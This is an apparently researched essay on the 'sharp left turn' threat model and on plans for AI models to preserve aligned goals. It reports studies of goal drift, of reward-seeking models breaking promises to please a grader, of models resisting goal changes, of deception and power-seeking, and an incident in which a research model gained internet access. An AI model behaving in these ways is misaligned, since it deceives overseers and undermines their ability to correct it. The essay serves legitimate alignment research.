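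The researchers then trained the models on correct answers to the same questions. Harmfulness fell only to 0.43, but the models' self-ratings fell to 0.14. The largest model had mostly recovered, while the two smaller ones rated themselves as far better than they were. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since the harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Still, the self-ratings reflected a large change but missed much of the remaining harm, which is a problem for a plan that depends on catching subtle changes. The models had no opportunity to resist the training, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have.

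### Keeping a goal through a long task

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report* (2025), by Arike and colleagues, measured it over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All the agents they evaluated tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something pushed them toward a competing goal. The agents seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the text.

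Newer models appear to do much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents told to maximize a simulated hedge fund's profits while messages and news pushed them to invest in low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly.

Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the original goal. In another version, agents had instructions to reduce emissions for a while and then return to maximizing profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch, most identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the environmental stocks they already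 held.

The goals in these experiments came from a prompt, so they may be easier to dislodge than goals that training has built into the weights. But a similar takeover could happen during a jump. If OpenMind's system learns by reading its own notes, those notes will come from earlier, weaker versions of itself, and it could adopt their mistakes, even ones it would never have made on its own.

### Christiano's four routes to new capabilities

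Part 2 draws on Paul Christiano's reply to Soares for a more detailed account of how a model could stay aligned. Christiano found Soares's scenario too vague and described four ways a model might gain capabilities that could challenge an alignment plan.

A model might search internally for hypotheses that fit its data or policies that work well. Christiano thinks aligning this search is very similar to aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't apply their methods to it directly and must instead make sure gradient descent produces a model whose internal search is aligned. Training must reward an aligned search, and such a search must be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. Christiano tentatively thought his group's approaches could meet the first condition if they worked at all. He found the second difficult to assess without a clearer alignment scheme, but saw no reason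 in principle for it to be hard. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest using ELK to help with this.

Natural selection might also occur among a model's patterns of thought. Patterns that gain influence would come to dominate its behavior, even if the model never predicted that they would work well. The human equivalent would be ideas that are good at spreading and eventually override people's goals. Christiano thinks this could be trickier because the optimizer has less control over it. He hopes that the approach to internal search would work here too, or that developers could run deliberate searches more powerful than the accidental selection. He calls the second option tough, but not obviously impossible.

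The remaining routes are reasoning about how to think better and designing new algorithms. For both, Christiano mainly hopes that an aligned model will try to think in an aligned way. It could still fail, just as people who want humanity to flourish might build AI systems whose goal is to make paperclips. But the model would also see this as a problem and try to solve it. Christiano thinks people should treat the model as they treat future humans, who may face their own alignment problems, and try to set it up for success. Both new problems and solutions would arrive faster than they do for humans.

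Christiano relies on the model to guard its own goals only when it reasons about thinking or designs new algorithms. For internal search and selection among thoughts, developers must have done more of the work beforehand, which makes it harder to find a suitable model. Christiano also hopes that solutions will keep up with problems, which is close to what Soares denies. But Soares was mostly describing systems whose own reasoning doesn't support their good behavior. A model that really wants to stay aligned should get better at it as it gets smarter, though it might still invent dangerous methods faster than it learns to check them.

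### How exact the preservation has to be

The plan can tolerate less error if the jump produces an expected utility maximizer, because the maximizer's ranking of outcomes has to belong to a small set that people could safely let it maximize. Suppose the candidate's ranking includes the other players' success but leaves out their freedom to stop playing. A maximizer would keep them playing forever if this made them even slightly more successful. A less consistent agent might let them stop, either out of habit or because it has conflicting preferences.

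Krakovna and her co-authors don't assume that the jump would produce a maximizer. Humans became more goal-directed as they got better at planning, but they still have many inconsistent preferences. Complete consistency may be very hard to achieve, and if so, a somewhat inaccurate copy of good goals could be enough. This is a reason for hope, but the evidence comes from one species, which can't edit its own brain. A commenter on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* noted that AI systems won't have that limitation.

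Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and Phuong also describe several ways the model could fail. It might be too bad at introspection to detect subtle changes to its goals, or too bad at planning to foresee that a modification will eventually change them. Becoming a maximizer with the wrong ranking is a special case of poor planning. Preserving good goals might also require a deep understanding of what humans want, which the model probably wouldn't have before the jump. The people helping the model might also be unable to tell whether it has learned to align its internal search, or to communicate with it well enough to help it with its own alignment problems.

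### When the old goals survive and still go wrong

One commenter argued that part 2 had missed the main way a sharp left turn could go wrong. In the commenter's view, the system keeps its old goals, but doing what people wanted was never the best way to achieve them, and this becomes visible only when the system is more capable. Suppose the fourth candidate's goal is for players to get what they want. Before the jump, it helps them win, but afterward it can persuade them to want things that are easy to provide, which satisfies the same goal.

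Krakovna replied that, in her view, preserving a goal includes generalizing it correctly, and she agreed that this is a significant challenge for the plan. If a model is sufficiently aligned with the goal of being helpful to humans, she expects it to want feedback on how to apply that goal when its basic concepts change. In a further reply, another commenter, apparently a co-author, conceded that the plan does not address the problem because it assumes a goal-aligned model, and that a lot depends on the goals being good beforehand.

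Krakovna's answer works for a model that recognizes its goal has become ambiguous. Since players are getting what they want, the candidate in the example might see no ambiguity and so have no reason to ask. A model's reason for seeking feedback also matters. A model that wants to help people and one that wants their approval would both ask questions and act on the answers, but the one that wants approval would have no reason to correct people who approved of something bad for them.

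Recent evidence suggests that training can push models toward something like the second kind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that follows its grader usually behaves just like one that follows its developers, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy's said the reverse.

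The researchers then gave the models coding tasks they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Averaged across 14 evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on coding style over the run. Their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

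Højmark and colleagues note that the invented documents could have favored one side in ways they didn't control for. Their results also come mostly from coding, and safety training might have reduced the effect. But this change in what models pursue happened during ordinary training, without a sharp left turn. If training continues up to the jump, OpenMind can't assume that a candidate that passed its checks will have the same goals when the jump begins.

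### Guarding bad goals

The incentive to preserve goals applies equally to bad goals. If the candidates that passed the better test in the earlier hypothetical example preserved their goals perfectly, OpenMind would lock in bad goals about half the time. Developers would at least have some chance of correcting the goals of a model that was worse at preserving them.

Menon and colleagues raise a similar concern about goal drift. A deceptive agent is less dangerous if it can't pursue a goal steadily over a long task, so agents that resist drift may pose a greater threat and be harder to correct. Ideally, developers want a model that protects its goals from accidental changes but lets people change them. Hao and Ho's results don't show how to get one, because their models learned to reject proposals from a maintainer, who in practice might be trying to fix a mistake.

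## Whether an abrupt jump is likely, and what the authors concluded later

Part 2 depends heavily on the assumption that a sharp left turn will happen, which it doesn't defend. The assumption matters because a model that guards its own goals is useful to developers who are about to lose the ability to correct it, but mostly a hazard if they will keep that ability. Some critics doubt that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Others accept that they do, but doubt that the change will be abrupt.

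### Whether capabilities generalize further

Kumar, who co-wrote both parts, collected arguments about this in June 2022, with help from Krakovna, Varma, Phuong, Shah and others. He listed nine for and seven against.

Several of the nine restate what Soares and Yudkowsky said. One adds a mechanism to Yudkowsky's claim that alignment has no simple core. If general intelligence takes fewer rules to specify than doing what people mean, a training process that favors simple solutions will find a good approximation of intelligence first.

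A commenter thought the list still missed the main argument, about how developers notice problems. Developers can train a system on human approval, then look for failures and fix them. But finding failures also depends on human judgment, and people often can't tell what went wrong even in hindsight. Capabilities don't have this problem, because feedback on almost any difficult task selects for them. If OpenMind rewards its system for games that players rate highly, the system will learn to plan and to predict players, even if the ratings are a poor guide to what is good for them.

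Another commenter objected that a model needn't pursue the feedback it receives. Penalizing a lie changes whatever computation produced it, and the model may become more honest without caring about penalties. A third suggested using AI systems to help people give better feedback. The first commenter replied that, in nearly every case, helping people avoid being fooled would have to be easier than fooling them, because a hostile system would look for the exceptions. One response was that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed. This holds only if they understand what a plan will do, and a deceptive system would try to keep them from understanding it.

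The best counterargument is that a capable model has to learn an enormous amount about the world, but once it understands what people want, aligning it may only require directing it toward that. Kumar's example was GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train and only thousands to fine-tune for writing summaries. This is good evidence that directing a model at a task is cheap, but weaker evidence that the model will stay directed at the right thing, since the training that Højmark and colleagues studied pushed a model toward pleasing its grader.

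Kumar also included the argument that an abrupt jump is unlikely because companies will train hard on every skill that makes money. No large overhang will then build up, and developers can test their techniques on slightly weaker systems before relying on them for slightly stronger ones. This argument works well for skills that somebody can name and sell, but less well for an unidentified ingredient whose absence holds back many skills at once. Part 1's leading candidate for that ingredient was situational awareness, but models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 already recognize when people are testing them, and no sharp left turn followed. This makes a sudden jump from situational awareness look less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because awareness comes in degrees.

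### What made the human jump sudden

Evolution is the only known case of anything like a sharp left turn. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope attributes the jump to the removal of a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die, and only a slight change in the genes reaches the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned.

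Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives in culture. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. It also assumes that an update in a brain counts about as much as a step of evolution. That is a guess, but the gap is so large that the guess could be far off without changing the conclusion.

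AI developers use most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the result, so they don't throw away learning on this scale. Pope argues that to recreate the human jump, a developer would have to run an inner learning process with billions of times more optimization than the outer one, leave it unsupervised, and delete what it learned after each outer step. Researchers have tried milder versions of nested training. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process as on the outer one, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner part.

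Pope still thinks progress could become very fast, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and he thinks researchers can study both in advance using existing systems.

He also disputes Claim 2. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. For example, training on human feedback should need only ordinary engineering adjustments when the model's architecture changes. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, such as interpretability. This is a problem for part 2, where interpretability is one of the main ways to catch deception.

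A critic of the post replied that a human-level AI could reflect on its developers' alignment methods, including any bugs in them. None of Pope's eleven advances gives a model that ability. They show that alignment techniques survive changes in how people build models, but the sharp left turn is about a change in what a model can do to those techniques.

### Systems that keep learning on their own

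Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explained only part of human progress. Besides passing ideas on quickly, people have to select the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense and they get better at it with practice.

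This is also his answer to Pope's suggestion that an AI would have to run new experiments to learn much in a new field. Someone has to choose informative measurements and interpret them, and in any science some people learn far more than others from the same amount of data.

Byrnes replaces evolution with an imagined designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. Ev gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, tests them in the Africa of the time and then leaves. When she comes back, she finds ice cream, video games, contraception and drugs that suppress appetite. The human brain still has the same design, but people have kept inventing new options, so the drives that worked well in Ev's tests now apply to choices she never considered.

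An AI that could generate, judge and accumulate ideas on its own would likewise keep moving itself away from its training conditions. Its capabilities would survive the move but its goals might not because, as Yudkowsky argues, the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not bad goals. Alignment could therefore fail even if the transition were slow. Byrnes expects it to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he also expects people to waste the time.

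One reader was more optimistic, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for initial training grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Doubling the accuracy would then take about a million times as much computing power (2²⁰), so models should improve gradually. Byrnes replied that the estimate is about a different kind of improvement. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with almost the same brains, and without anyone outside the species supplying better training.

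In 2025 Byrnes thought that released models did no significant open-ended learning of this kind, because what they worked out in a conversation didn't correct their permanent knowledge. AI systems have since settled long-standing mathematical conjectures. But software can check a formal proof, and Byrnes is mainly concerned with fields such as law, business strategy or philosophy, where answers can't be checked as reliably. He concedes that developers can supervise an AI much more closely than Ev supervised humans, so a lot depends on whether people can keep up with what the system is working out.

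### Christiano's complaint about vagueness

Byrnes at least describes a process that could undo alignment. Christiano had complained that Soares named new sources of capability without saying why existing alignment work couldn't handle them. Christiano's own group, the Alignment Research Center, tests its ideas on specific kinds of thinking that might generalize far beyond training, such as modeling cause and effect accurately, making longer chains of valid deductions, or continuing to learn by trial and error after release. For each, the group asks whether a proposed alignment technique would still work and adds any gap to its list of problems.

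Christiano knew of no technique that survived all the ordinary problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn. Existing techniques had plenty of failures, but these were more basic. He suspected that the argument had "fatal holes" that its vagueness concealed.

A commenter answered that stating the problem precisely might be the hardest part of solving it, in which case researchers who work only on precise problems will miss it. Christiano said he wasn't asking for a formal statement, only for examples that people could discuss and that might change someone's mind. That is a fair request of a theory meant to guide research. Part 1 partly meets it with the example of a system that learns from its own notes. This is a definite process, and gradient descent can't correct knowledge that never passed through it. But Part 1 doesn't explain why good dispositions already in the weights would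 stop governing how the system uses the notes.

### How the authors' views moved

Krakovna's team had doubts about the scenario from the beginning. On the day part 1 appeared, it published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), a survey in which eight members responded anonymously to Yudkowsky's list. One mostly disagreed that high intelligence would differ drastically from lower intelligence, because this claim relied on the sharp left turn, "which doesn't seem that likely to me". Another accepted that capabilities might grow fast, but not necessarily discontinuously. A third expected AI development to get "very crazy very fast" at around human level. The team listed whether capabilities will increase smoothly among its main points of disagreement.

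Just over three weeks before part 2, the team published what it called a consensus threat model. Everyone who worked on either part signed it, according to the team's list of its posts. It describes the route the team considered most likely if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. In this route, two faults in training combine. Developers sometimes reward behavior that a well-motivated AI wouldn't choose, and a system may also stay competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal there. The system then seeks power because power helps with its goal, and it deceives the people who might stop it.

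Krakovna later reviewed part 1 and still endorsed its claims, but she described the sharp left turn as a special case of this consensus model. The broader model requires capabilities to generalize far (Claim 1) and people to fail to intervene (Claim 3), but capabilities don't have to arrive all at once or in a jump. It also requires only a weak version of Claim 2, in which some techniques fall short on more powerful systems. For example, OpenMind's interpretability tools might miss deceptive reasoning because they aren't good enough yet, even though such tools could still work on the new system in principle. Krakovna expected most failures to be of this kind.

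This makes the risk more plausible, since fewer things have to go wrong. One commenter thought the consensus model still assumed too much, because training on human approval already rewards deceiving people, whether or not a system plans to seek power. One of the model's authors disagreed and put the odds at perhaps 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. Krakovna later commented that she was unsure whether language models would become goal-directed enough for deceptive alignment.

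In a review of the team's survey, Krakovna looked back on developments in 2023 and found that the best language models seemed "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability", meaning that they were less driven by the outcomes of their actions than she would have expected of such capable systems. She still considered them one of the safest paths to AGI, and thought their ability to deceive lagged slightly behind their usefulness for alignment research. She warned that this could change, and results from Højmark and colleagues suggest that it may have begun to change.

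Although Krakovna had doubts about a jump, she still put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at around 10% in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. She said she worried most about misaligned AI seeking power, and based about 60% of her view on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples.

By April 2025, three of part 2's authors, Krakovna, Varma and Shah, were working from nearly the opposite assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Kenton, Orr and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, sets out Google DeepMind's approach. They assume that progress will be approximately continuous, so general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. Developers can then find flaws in a safety technique by trying it on each new system before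 the next, more capable one arrives. This was now their main plan, and a real jump would defeat it. They weren't contradicting an earlier forecast, because part 2 had only asked what to do if a jump occurred.

### Fast progress without a jump

Kenton and colleagues also allow for progress that is continuous but very fast, because AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. Claim 3 could then hold even if claim 1b is false. Suppose OpenMind's models become dangerous at 100 points on some scale of capability, the first warning signs appear at 88, and the company needs eight months to prepare. If its models gain one point a month, it has a year, which is enough. If they gain two points a month, it has only six months and runs out of time. Neither case involves a jump, and OpenMind could test a model at every point on the scale. If its models jumped from 85 to 105, it would never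 have a model that showed the warning signs.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about speed. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR, saying it could speed up other developers.

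Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if that help kept the company on a trend it would otherwise have fallen below, but the size of the effect is unclear.

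If METR is right, Anthropic has about half as much time to notice and fix each new problem as it would have had at the old pace. That supports the version of Claim 3 in which people see the danger but run out of time. It isn't evidence for Claim 1b, since models that improve twice as fast still pass through all the intermediate levels, and Google DeepMind's steady index is mild evidence against a jump. Neither company's figures have much bearing on Byrnes's scenario, because they measure how quickly researchers, with AI help, produce better models, while he is worried about what one system could learn after its developers stop improving it.

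### Whether developers can stop

The strong version of Claim 3, that people can't intervene at all, now has a counterexample of sorts. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

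OpenAI noticed a problem, stopped, and changed how it worked before continuing. But this case was much easier than the one part 1 describes, because the model's access was limited and the company had time to understand what had happened. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, so they are little help against a change that nobody notices. And an eleven-day pause at one company falls far short of what developers might need if they discovered that their techniques no longer worked, especially if their competitors kept going.

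The commenter who thought the sharp left turn mattered little for decisions was mostly right, because searching for good goals beforehand would be worthwhile even if no jump came. But how firmly a model should hold on to its goals depends on the jump. If developers expect to lose control suddenly, they have reason to want a model that would resist almost any change to its goals once they are good. Developers who expect to be able to pause, find mistakes and retrain should want a model that lets them do so, even when it believes its goals are already good.
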